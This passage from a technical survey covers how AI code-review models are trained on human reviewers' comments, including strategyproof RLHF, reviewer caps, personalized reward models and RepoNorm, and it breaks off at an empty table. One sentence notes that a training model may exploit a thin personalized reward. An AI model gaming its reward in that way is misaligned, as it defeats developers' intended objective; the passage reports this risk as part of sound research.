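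Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether any training method can be strategyproof, meaning that no one can get a result they like better by misrepresenting their preferences. Existing methods that combine several people's rewards, including max-min training, are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single person can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

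A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward. With 11 reviewers, that is about 9%. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. By a classic theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed person or always chooses between the same two options. Always following one reviewer is strategyproof because that reviewer has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence.

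They propose a compromise based on the median. Their method estimates each person's reward separately and takes the median for each feature of the output. It also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by judging each candidate policy on its worst plausible value. Suppose five reviewers score early returns at −1, −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 relative to the alternative. Both the mean and the median are −0.2. If the last reviewer exaggerates and reports 5 instead of 0.6, the mean rises to 0.68, but the median stays at −0.2.

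This makes the method approximately strategyproof under certain assumptions, including that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The remaining gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. That is a serious problem when the average reviewer in CodeReviewer has left only 13 comments. A median would also ignore a reviewer who is the only one of eleven to know that a change will cause a crash.

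### Limiting one reviewer's influence

Simpler remedies limit how much any one reviewer's comments count, whatever the reason for writing them, without trying to remove the incentive to lie. Every such limit reduces the influence of individual taste but loses some information.

To see the trade-off, let $\sigma_t^2$ again be the variance of reviewers' tastes and $\sigma_e^2$ that of one-off errors. If comment $i$ has weight $v_i$, the variance of the weighted average is

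$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{J_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of comments. For the repository with 1,000 comments, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | First reviewer's share | Effective reviewers | Effective comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies for ownership of at least 5% | 86% | 1.4 | 784 |
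| Weight $e^{1+o}$ | 72% | 1.9 | 940 |
| Every comment equal | 60% | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| Square-root weights | 28% | 7.7 | 700 |
| At most 100 comments per reviewer | 20% | 9.6 | 500 |
| Every reviewer equal | 9% | 11 | 481 |

A cap is the easiest rule to apply. Zhu and colleagues capped pull requests per repository, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on a pull request, so that one very talkative reviewer can't distort its statistics. In the example, a cap of 100 discards half of the data, but it is still worthwhile on a question of taste, because weighting every comment equally would give a lower variance only if $\sigma_e^2$ were more than 272 times $\sigma_t^2$.

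For bugs, if reviewers share a standard and differ only through independent errors, $\sigma_t^2$ is zero and only the number of comments matters. A cap would then throw away 500 useful examples, all from the person who probably knows the code best. It therefore makes sense to cap comments about naming and layout more tightly than comments about crashes, though a person or another model would have to sort them first.

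Square-root weights keep every comment and make a reviewer's total weight proportional to the square root of their number of comments, so 600 comments count about four times as much as 40 instead of 15 times. However, they favour people who comment rarely. A visitor's only comment would get about 24 times the weight of one comment from the 600-comment reviewer, and Lin and colleagues found visitors' comments the least informative.

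A third option is to limit how far each person can move the model in one training step. The gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. The developer adds up the gradients from reviewer $j$'s comments in a batch and shrinks the total, $g_j$, if its length exceeds a limit $C$:

$$g_j \leftarrow g_j \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert g_j \rVert}\right).$$

Unlike a cap, this also keeps a few unusual comments from having a large effect, but it does little to offset differences in comment volume when batches are small. Lin and colleagues trained on 72 comments at a time out of 141,259. A reviewer with 600 comments would appear in about one of every three batches, usually with only one comment, so there would be nothing to add up. That reviewer would still influence 15 times as many steps as one with 40 comments. To limit total influence, the developer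 would have to choose reviewers first and then their comments, or give each reviewer a budget for the whole training run. Computing separate gradients for each reviewer also slows training.

Developers could try to identify which reviewers give reliable feedback instead of limiting prolific ones. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), users compare answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, and their choices indicate how much weight their feedback deserves. A similar test for code could track how often a reviewer prefers corrected code to a version with a known bug. This would measure skill more directly than code ownership does, but a reviewer who finds every bug can still have unusual taste.

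Projects could also spread reviews more evenly. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* simulated this by replacing one reviewer of each pull request with someone an algorithm recommended. An algorithm that looked for experts with few open reviews made the workload more even, but it also raised the number of files that at most one active developer knew by 46%. An algorithm that also considered who was likely to stay on the project reduced that number by 28% and lowered a standard measure of workload inequality by 12%. In Rust, it cut the busiest fifth's share of reviews from 84% to 68%. The simulations can't show whether the new reviewers would have written equally good comments.

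### Retraining without one reviewer

A reviewer's share of the loss is only a proxy for their influence. If a reviewer writes most of the comments but says what the others would have said, removing those comments changes little. Retraining the model without that reviewer's comments and comparing the results tests their influence directly.

Suppose the reviewer with 60% of the data prefers early returns in 95% of comparisons, and the ten others prefer them in 5%. With everyone included, early returns again win 59% of comparisons. They win 5% if the first reviewer is removed, and 61% if any one of the others is removed instead. The model's style depends on one person, and the test would show this even if the developers had not suspected a problem with return statements.

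Removing 600 comments also shrinks the dataset, so for a fair comparison, a second model should be trained without 600 comments chosen at random from all reviewers. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each version needs several runs. Geva and colleagues used random splits of equal size and ran each experiment at least three times, but they measured how well a model predicted the missing person, not how much its other outputs changed. For the writer of 24% of OpenBookQA, the drop was only 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. So a person who wrote a large share of the data isn't always hard to predict from everyone else's examples.

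Testing each reviewer requires a new set of training runs, which rules out testing all 10,583 accounts. A developer could test only the most active reviewer in each large repository, or remove several reviewers at once and investigate further if the model changes.

### A maintainer's authority beyond the project

A good reply to these objections is that if a lead maintainer decides what a project accepts, a model that has learned the maintainer's preferences is right about that project. Reducing the maintainer's influence on the model would make its advice less accurate, and contributors would still have to revise their code to satisfy the maintainer.

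Concentration can also be a sign of a healthy project. *Analyzing the Productivity of GitHub Teams based on Formation Phase Activity* (2020) found that work was more concentrated in high-performing teams than in low-performing ones, regardless of team size. But this is a correlation, and it covers all recorded activity, not only reviews. A productive team may have an unusually energetic founder, but that wouldn't make the founder's preferences about how to write return statements any better.

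Some projects also give reviewers authority formally. On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists the people responsible for reviewing particular files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) found that about 7% of the most-starred repositories use it, often for build settings, dependency lists and licences. When a project adopts the feature, the listed owners review more and make more of the approval and merge decisions, but they take part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touch their files.

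An owner's authority covers particular files in one project, but a loss weight based on ownership changes parameters that the model uses for every project. Ownership weights also shift influence between projects. Suppose two repositories have 270 comments each. In one, a single maintainer with ownership of 0.9 wrote all the comments, and in the other, 20 reviewers with ownership of 0.05 each shared the work. If each comment is weighted by its reviewer's ownership, the first repository receives about 95% of the total weight, only because one person runs it.

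Ownership isn't a consistent measure of experience across projects. Someone who had reviewed 1% of the 32,400 reviewed pull requests in Kubernetes would have handled 324, yet the formula would give their comments slightly less weight than those of someone who had reviewed 250 out of 2,500 in another project.

Some of what experienced reviewers teach seems to transfer between projects. Lin and colleagues tested their models on projects that were absent from the training data, so the additional functional issues the models raised did not depend only on knowledge of a particular project. A missing null check, for example, is a problem in almost any project. Other changes are harder to interpret. None of the unweighted model's 100 comments asked for better documentation, but each weighted model wrote between one and six that did. The graders considered these comments applicable, but KVM's maintainers,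 who almost never want formal function comments, might reject some similar requests.

Retraining the model without the maintainer's comments can separate these cases if developers test the new model both inside and outside the maintainer's project. If its advice gets worse only inside, the maintainer was teaching local conventions. If it misses more bugs everywhere, the comments contained knowledge useful in other projects too. If it agrees more with reviewers elsewhere, the original model was applying the maintainer's preferences to projects where the maintainer has no authority.

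## Reward models fitted to individual reviewers and projects

A separate reward can be fitted to each reviewer or project, so that a maintainer's preferences apply only where the maintainer has authority. Capping a prolific reviewer's comments, by contrast, still leaves every project with the same reward. Reviewers can differ in strictness (how readily they object) or taste (which version of the code they prefer), and a method that corrects for one may not correct for the other. Researchers have tested methods for fitting individual rewards on chat answers, summaries, harm ratings and food choices, but there seems to be no published test on code review.

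### Partial pooling

Suppose reviewers rate changes out of 10, and one reviewer's ratings average a point lower than colleagues would give the same changes. After 100 ratings, this reviewer is probably strict. After four, the gap could easily be luck. Partial pooling handles both cases by mixing the reviewer's own average, $\bar y_j$, with the average for all reviewers, $\mu$:

$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j\,\bar y_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\mu, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}.$$

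Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true strictness across reviewers (not the penalty coefficient $\tau$ used in training), and $V_j$ is the noise variance of reviewer $j$'s average. If single ratings have noise variance $\sigma^2$, then $V_j = \sigma^2/n_j$ for a reviewer with $n_j$ ratings. This weight minimizes the expected squared error, $\omega^2 V + (1-\omega)^2\tau^2$.

Let $\tau^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, so reviewers typically differ by half a point and single ratings typically vary by two points. Four ratings give $V = 1$ and a weight of $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so the reviewer who seems one point harsher is estimated to be 0.2 points harsher. With 100 ratings, the weight is $0.25/0.29 = 0.86$.

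| Ratings | Weight on own average | Error using own average only | Error using everyone's average | Error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Reviewers in the traceable part of CodeReviewer left 13 comments on average, which matches the middle row. Partial pooling helps most in this range, where neither average works well alone.

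Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this idea to reward models. The method takes the score $\hat r(x)$ that a shared reward model gives to an output and predicts the rating $s_{ji}$ that person $j$ would give it:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}.$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is the person's baseline, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points their rating rises for each extra point of reward. PEBS leaves the shared reward model unchanged and first fits both numbers separately for each person. It then estimates $\tau^2$ by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce, and pulls each slope toward the average. It does the same for the offsets.

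In code review, the offset could be misleading because projects don't assign reviews at random. If a senior reviewer gets the riskiest changes, their low scores partly reflect the code. Including $\hat r(x)$ corrects for this only to the extent that the shared reward model gives risky code lower scores.

### Results and failures of PEBS

Raj's main test used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chat answers from 0 to 100. The 1,394 raters in the test had between 6 and 144 ratings each.

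| Correction | Error in predicted rating (root mean square) | Compared with one shared correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate fit for each person | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the improvement comes from treating raters separately. Partial pooling then lowers the error by another 0.4 points. Partially pooled offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while slopes alone reduced it by only 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. PEBS is therefore mostly learning how high each person usually rates.

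The reduction was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when the test held out whole conversations. P-GenRM, a competing method that groups people around learned prototypes, did better on the second test, with a reduction of 8.13%.

PEBS also failed in several ways that matter for code review:

- With about three ratings per person, it predicted worse than the shared correction. It moved ahead from five ratings, while separate fits needed 20 to break even. With known variances, partial pooling should never do worse on average, so the likely problem is estimating the variances from so little data.
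- It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. A person with few ratings and a truly unusual standard ends up too close to the average.
- The gains did not carry over to every reward model. In a test that treated five quality attributes as if they were raters, the error on coherence fell by 42% with one base model, Phi-3-medium, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B.
- On MultiPref, where people expressed preferences between chat answers on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an improvement of 18%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. The formula assumes continuous ratings with bell-shaped variation.

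The MultiPref result is the most worrying of these, because Gerrit's scale also has only five values.

### Why correcting strictness leaves taste alone

Raj proves that PEBS can't change which output ranks first for a given person, as long as that person's slope is positive. Suppose the shared reward is 0.8 for the version of a method that returns an empty list and 0.3 for the version that returns `null`. A lenient reviewer with slope 2 and offset 7 would rate them 8.6 and 7.6, and a harsh one with slope 4 and offset 2 would rate them 5.2 and 3.2. Both prefer the empty list. On PRISM, the reward model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both with and without partial pooling.

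The correction is useful when training uses the ratings themselves or compares ratings from different people. If the reviewer whose 100 ratings average a point low and a typical reviewer each give a 6 to different changes, the first reviewer's change is probably better by about 0.86 points. Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the relabelled pairs. Accuracy on people absent from training rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model and 8.8 for a Llama model, though the Llama figure comes from a single run. These gains don't contradict the proof because relabelling changes the training data.

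A negative slope would reverse every ranking at once. (One of the 1,394 PRISM raters got a slightly negative slope.) Suppose the shared reward slightly favours early returns and strongly favours code without crashes. A reviewer in repository B, where the convention is a single exit point, wants the opposite return style but still wants code that doesn't crash. No single slope can express both preferences. PEBS can therefore correct for harsh and lenient reviewers, but it can't reverse one preference while keeping the others.

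### Reviewers within repositories

Raj pulls every rater toward one overall average. In code review, it makes more sense to pull a reviewer toward the average for their repository, and the repository toward the average for all repositories. This takes two applications of the same formula:

$$\hat\theta_{jk} = \omega_{jk}\,\bar y_{jk} + (1-\omega_{jk})\,\hat m_k, \qquad \hat m_k = \Omega_k\,\bar m_k + (1-\Omega_k)\,\mu.$$

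Here $\bar y_{jk}$ is the average for reviewer $j$ in repository $k$, and $\bar m_k$ is a weighted average over the repository's reviewers. Let $\tau_J^2$ be the variance between reviewers in the same repository and $\tau_R^2$ the variance between repositories, which is also the numerator of the intraclass correlation. The weights are

$$\omega_{jk} = \frac{\tau_J^2}{\tau_J^2 + \sigma^2/n_{jk}}, \qquad \Omega_k = \frac{\tau_R^2}{\tau_R^2 + 1/\sum_j h_{jk}}, \qquad h_{jk} = \frac{1}{\tau_J^2 + \sigma^2/n_{jk}},$$

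and each reviewer counts toward $\bar m_k$ in proportion to $h_{jk}$.

For a repository with 20 reviewers who have 13 ratings each, $\Omega_k = 0.90$ if both variances are 0.25 and $\sigma^2 = 4$. If the repository's reviewers average 0.8 points below the overall mean, its estimate is $0.90 \times (-0.8) = -0.72$, which is also the starting estimate for a newcomer with no ratings. After four ratings that average 2 points below the overall mean, the newcomer's estimate is $0.2 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times (-0.72) = -0.98$.

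This model also limits a prolific reviewer's influence without needing a cap. More comments from one reviewer make that reviewer's views clearer, but they do not show whether colleagues agree. In the earlier example, one reviewer wrote 600 of a repository's 1,000 comments and ten others wrote 40 each. Here $h$ is 3.9 for the first reviewer and 2.9 for each of the others, so the first reviewer contributes 12% of the repository's estimate instead of 60%.

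For the Linux kernel, the model would need another level for subsystems, and a reviewer who works in several repositories isn't nested within a single one. The quantity $\theta$ could also represent something other than strictness, such as how strongly a reviewer prefers early returns. Partial pooling would then represent taste, but only on questions someone listed in advance.

### Learning shared dimensions of taste

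Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn these dimensions from the comparisons themselves. Their reward model produces $B$ scores for each output instead of one, and each person has a set of weights that combine them:

$$r_j(x, y) = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{R}(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{jb}\,R_b(x, y).$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Training fits the weights and the shared scores together, and each comparison must be labelled with the person who made it.

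Suppose the first score favours early returns by 3 points, the second favours a single exit by 3 points, and both favour a bug fix by 4. Weights of (1, 0) describe a reviewer in repository A, where the convention is early returns, and weights of (0, 1) describe a reviewer in repository B, where the convention is a single exit. Both reviewers want the bug fixed. During training, Bose and colleagues divide each person's loss by their number of comparisons, so someone with 600 comparisons influences the shared scores no more than someone with 40.

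In a version tested on simulated annotators, Freedman drops the rule against negative weights. A single score for return style could then be used for both repositories, with a positive weight in A and a negative one in B.

For a new reviewer, LoRe keeps the shared scores fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than fitting a whole reward model. But this step doesn't pull the weights toward the average. If a new reviewer's only comparison favours early returns, the best-fitting weights in the example are (1, 0), as if the reviewer belonged entirely to A.

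On PRISM, LoRe's reported accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward. For people absent from training, the figures were 71.0% and 61.0%, a surprisingly large gain given that LoRe had fewer than four comparisons from each of them on average. The scores in these experiments are linear functions of fixed features, so LoRe would reduce to a pooled reward if it gave everyone the same weights. If the two models were equally well trained, the whole 10-point gain for new people must come from those few comparisons.

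In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe and found no gain on PRISM. They also tested their own method, VRF. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over people who were and were not in the training data.

| Dataset | Pooled, Bose | LoRe, Bose | Pooled, Lee | LoRe, Lee | VRF, Lee |
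|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM chat ratings | 62.5 | 71.0 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Choices between summaries | 63.7 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 95.3 |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Bose and colleagues trained a new final layer on fixed features from an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all of a much smaller model. Still, LoRe's gain on PRISM clearly depends on the set-up. The simulated users are the easiest test for both methods because their preferences have exactly the form the methods assume. The dataset's creators scored answers with ten existing reward models, and each simulated user's preferences are a weighted sum of those scores. With real people, the most dependable gains are between one and three points.

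### Allowing for uncertainty about a reviewer

VRF uses the same kind of reward as LoRe but finds a new person's weights differently. It reads a few of their past comparisons and turns each into a bell curve over possible tastes, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. It combines them by giving more weight to the more certain ones:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

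Each shared score also has a bell curve of its own, and it gets more weight the closer its curve is to the person's. If $d_b$ is the squared distance between the two curves and $\lambda$ is a constant, then

$$w_b = \frac{e^{-d_b/\lambda}}{\sum_c e^{-d_c/\lambda}}.$$

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the scores that matter for a person disagree. If $m$ is the weighted average lead of one version over another, and $v$ is the weighted variance of that lead across the scores, the predicted probability is

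$$P = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

In the example with return styles, suppose the model gives a new reviewer weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The average lead for early returns is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$, which would normally mean an 86% chance that the reviewer prefers them. The variance is 5.76, and correcting for it lowers the chance to 73%. The correction is useful because training can turn an overconfident reward into a fixed habit. A standard measure of the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual choices was 68% lower on PRISM for VRF than for a pooled reward. However, the variance doesn't distinguish a reviewer the model has little information about from one with mixed tastes.

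Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PRISM with one to nine comparisons per new person. Its lead over the next-best method was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 percentage points. VRF finds the weights in 0.6 milliseconds because it needs no further training, while methods that fit weights to each new person take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

Freedman cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough to fit a new person's weights. That finding comes from PReF, a related method that did less well in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. On the most diverse simulated users, PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for people in the training data but 81.1% for new ones, below the pooled reward's 90.5%.

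### Choosing a reward from the context

Shen and colleagues don't need to know who made each comparison. Their method, MiCRo, learns $K$ separate rewards and a router, a small network that decides how much each one should count for a given prompt $x$ and description of the context $c$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x, c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x, c)\;\text{sigmoid}\big(r_k(x, a) - r_k(x, b)\big).$$

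They first train the rewards and the router on ordinary comparisons without any context. A penalty keeps the router from relying on a single reward. They then tune the router on a small set of comparisons that come with a written context, such as a request for scientific rigour. For each comparison, a reward's weight rises if it predicted the choice well:

$$\text{new } f_k \propto f_k\, e^{-L_k/\lambda},$$

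where $L_k$ is the loss of reward $k$ on that comparison. Suppose two rewards start with equal weight, and a reviewer chooses an early return. If the first reward gave this choice a 95% chance and the second gave it 5%, then with $\lambda = 1$ their new weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The router learns to predict such weights from the text, so it can handle a new reviewer or project without any of their comparisons if the description is good enough.

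Tuning MiCRo took 50 labelled examples for each quality users might ask for. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chat answers, MiCRo's accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 76.3% for a single reward. On RPR, where each comparison comes with an explicit criterion, MiCRo's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 65.9% for the single reward.

The training data behind the large gain on RPR were unusually contradictory, because Shen and colleagues had removed comparisons on which all the criteria agreed. The single reward got 33% of comparisons right for scientific rigour, much worse than guessing, while MiCRo got 81%. But MiCRo's accuracy was lower for creativity and storytelling. When they trained on other datasets and tested on RPR, the gain over a single reward was between one and four points.

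A further experiment suggests that examples can be more informative than descriptions. Shen and colleagues kept MiCRo's rewards but chose their weights using 16 labelled comparisons per criterion instead of a written context. Accuracy on RPR rose to 89.7%, though the comparisons came from the test data. The main limitation for code review is that the written contexts describe what the user wants, and some are synthetic. A reviewer's or repository's name doesn't provide that information until the model has examples of their decisions.

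### Learning a reviewer from examples in the prompt

A model can also adapt without any change to its parameters if it receives a reviewer's past comparisons along with the new one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple version. Let $\tilde\phi_l$ describe the difference between the two options in comparison $l$, and let $z_l$ be 1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. For a new pair $q$, the predicted chance of choosing the option that $z = 1$ stands for is

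$$P = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\tilde\phi_l^\top U\,\tilde\phi_q\right).$$

The model predicts a person's choice on a new pair from their past choices, giving more weight to those made on similar pairs. Training on many people determines the matrix $U$, which defines similarity.

They prove that for some people, this model gives the wrong probabilities even with unlimited examples, because each choice shows only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. Someone who picks early returns 95% of the time has an average vote of 0.90, and someone who picks them 99.9% of the time has an average of 0.998. These averages are close, but the second person's reward gap is more than twice as large (6.9 against 2.9), so no fixed multiplier can turn both averages into the right gaps.

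Sun and colleagues' proof covers only this simple kind of model, although they present the result as a basic limit of learning from choices alone. Fitting Bradley-Terry weights directly, as LoRe does for a new person, can recover the strength of preferences from enough varied choices. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to decide, since close calls take longer. In their model of decision-making, half the average vote divided by the average time gives the reward gap exactly.

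On real data, they used choices between foods by 42 people and held out some of the participants as a new type of person.

| Past choices in the prompt | Accuracy on new people, choices only | Accuracy with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Sun and colleagues didn't compare these results with a pooled reward, so the gain from personalization is unknown. Response time would also be hard to use in code review, where the wait for a review mostly depends on how busy the reviewer is. Gerrit scores and "Nit" labels would be more practical signs of how strongly a reviewer objects.

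### How accurate personalized rewards are

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested existing reward models and general-purpose models on personal preferences in three domains. The best frontier model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. Newer models may do better, but larger models didn't consistently score higher. In one family, the 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version in all three domains. PEBS can't raise these scores because they depend only on which answer ranks first.

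Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found an even weaker relationship with human judgement. They had language models write a generic and a personalized answer, and three annotators rated which was better. The reward models they trained to predict these ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the actual ratings. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than the generic ones.

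The reward models had plenty of room for improvement, even though the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other. A model can agree with annotators more closely than they agree with one another, because its predictions don't have to contain their individual errors. If those errors are independent, a model that predicted exactly what the annotators had in common would have a correlation of about 0.57 with each of them and 0.77 with their average.

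This finding is also not a direct test of methods like LoRe. Each reward model predicted ratings for everyone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewards fitted to individual users might do better. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers whose conversations they had not taken part in. The code review equivalent would be to ask someone outside a project whether a comment suits its maintainer, which is a poor substitute for asking the maintainer.

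Better accuracy on comparisons may not lead to better output, either. Raj cites a benchmark by Rezk and colleagues (2025) in which a personalized reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the resulting policy's accuracy.

### Reviewers with few comments and new repositories

Few reviewers leave enough comments to fit an individual reward model. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents in public repositories. Only 173 had 20 or more reviews, and 52 had 50 or more. The 400 reviewers wrote 10,104 inline comments, or about 25 each on all subjects combined, even though they were unusually active. By contrast, Bose and colleagues used 50 comparisons for each new person in their test on summaries, all on the same task.

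With so few examples, random choices can look like a preference. A reviewer with no preference will choose the same side in three out of three comparisons a quarter of the time. Across ten such questions, a model that treated unanimous choices as evidence enough would infer two or three preferences that don't exist. Partial pooling reduces this risk because it gives three comparisons little weight unless reviewers differ a lot on the question.

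The first comments in a new repository are more informative about its conventions when they come from several reviewers. With the variances used above, ten comments from one reviewer give the repository's own average a weight of 0.28, while single comments from ten reviewers give it 0.37. If only one person ever reviews, the weight can't exceed 0.5, even after thousands of comments, because the data can't separate that person's standard from the project's. A written rule or a statement that the maintainer decides could settle this. When a known reviewer joins a new repository, a model that carries over their personal weights may also bring in conventions from their old project. The nested model avoids this only if comments from the old project's other reviewers show which preferences were local.

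### When a mistake looks like a preference

Random mistakes average out over time, but a reviewer who always overlooks the same problem looks just like one who doesn't mind it. A reward model fitted to a reviewer who regularly accepts code with a missing `break` statement may learn that the bug is acceptable. Partial pooling won't prevent this if there are many examples, because the reviewer's own record would then get most of the weight (0.86 at 100 comments in the example above).

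*One Adapts to Any* (2026) proposes another way to fit rewards to individuals. It warns that a reward based only on someone's past feedback may overfit their earlier judgements and exaggerate extreme preferences. Such a reward may also be easier for a model in training to exploit, because it rests on limited data. As one safeguard, the paper suggests combining the personal reward with a shared model that filters out unsafe outputs.

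In code review, this could mean personalizing only some criteria:

$$r_{jk}(x, y) = r_{\text{shared}}(x, y) + \mathbf{w}_{jk}^\top \mathbf{s}(x, y).$$

The shared part would cover correctness and security, and the scores in $\mathbf{s}$ would cover matters such as naming and return style, with weights that depend on the reviewer and repository. The criterion-based reward models of Paul and colleagues, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, could supply the shared part. A large enough personal term could still outweigh a bug, so the weights would need a limit. The line between the shared and personal parts is also unclear in places. For example, returning `null` instead of an empty list can be a matter of style in one project and cause a crash in another.

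### The closest tests on code

The closest evidence comes from code completion, where a model predicts what a programmer will write next. *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (2025) describes experiments with 20 developers, ten from Apache projects and ten from Spring, a Java framework. The researchers fine-tuned models either on one developer's code or on code from the developer's whole organization, and counted how often the predictions exactly matched what the developer wrote.

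With Code Llama, an older 7-billion-parameter model, training on a developer's own code helped 18 of the 20 developers, but the improvement was statistically significant for only seven. Training on the organization's code gave a significant improvement for 11, with an average increase of about 6% in exact matches. The researchers also found that most of the benefit came from the organization's code when they used a different kind of model.

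This indirectly supports fitting the project first and the individual second, as the nested model does. An organization has more code to train on than any one developer, which may explain part of the difference. Completion also measures what people write, not what they object to in other people's code. In code review, *From Generic to Personalized* (2026) studies how to present review comments with explanations adapted to how individual developers solve problems, but it doesn't fit a reward to anyone's judgements.

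## Giving a model project conventions as text

A project with too few review comments to fit its own reward model may still be able to state each of its conventions in a sentence. KVM's maintainers, for example, can write that they almost never want formal function comments. Developers can therefore train one general model and give it a project's rules, or examples of the project's past reviews, whenever it works on that project. A rule supplied this way doesn't affect other projects, and maintainers can correct it by editing a file instead of retraining the model. Finding the rules is hard, and so is deciding which of them belong to the project and not just to one reviewer.

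### How RepoNorm finds conventions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, present RepoNorm, a system that collects a repository's conventions before a coding agent starts work. It represents each convention, or norm, as

$$n = (r, s, c, e),$$

where $r$ is the rule, $s$ is its scope (the files it governs), $c$ is the condition under which it applies, and $e$ is an exception, if there is one.

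Some norms come from documents. Suppose a contribution guide includes "For new tests, use pytest." A language model turns this into the rule "use pytest", with the scope `tests/**` (everything in the test folder), the condition "when adding new tests" and no exception. A separate check then compares each part with the source. A rule that required pytest for existing tests would fail this check, even if it quoted the guide accurately.

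RepoNorm infers other norms from the code. Its example is Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text. Jinja's filters are functions that transform a value, for example by picking the first item of a list.

1. A model notices that the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty.
2. It proposes a norm: every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value does this.
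3. A program lists the functions in Jinja's filter file. The model inspects them and labels each one as support, a counterexample, ineligible or unknown.
4. Two counterexamples turn up. For an empty sequence, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.
5. The model narrows the scope to filters that select an item from their input, which are `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max`, and repeats the check.

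If there are too many functions to inspect, RepoNorm takes a sample and records how many it left out. It also looks for shared code. Because `min` and `max` use the same helper function, their matching behaviour doesn't count as two independent pieces of support.

Norms from both sources then go through a final check, which ends in one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Basis | Jinja example |
|---|---|---|
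| Accepted | Current evidence supports the norm, and no conflict remains | The five selecting filters return the undefined value |
| Review | Something about the norm or its scope is still uncertain | The same norm, extended to an asynchronous filter that RepoNorm has not checked |
| Rejected | Current evidence contradicts the rule itself | `sum` must return the undefined value |

RepoNorm can search the repository's Git history to answer a specific question about a norm, but history alone isn't enough to accept or reject the norm. By default, the coding agent receives only the accepted norms, in text files organized by the paths they govern. Each norm is labeled "required", "recommended" or "observed". The Jinja norm is only "observed", because its support comes from how the code behaves.

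### Better compliance, uncertain correctness

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python repositories. They wrote 160 reference norms for these repositories, with help from language models, and built automated checks for the norms. Three models attempted every task with and without RepoNorm's files.

| Measure, without → with RepoNorm | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
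|---|---|---|---|
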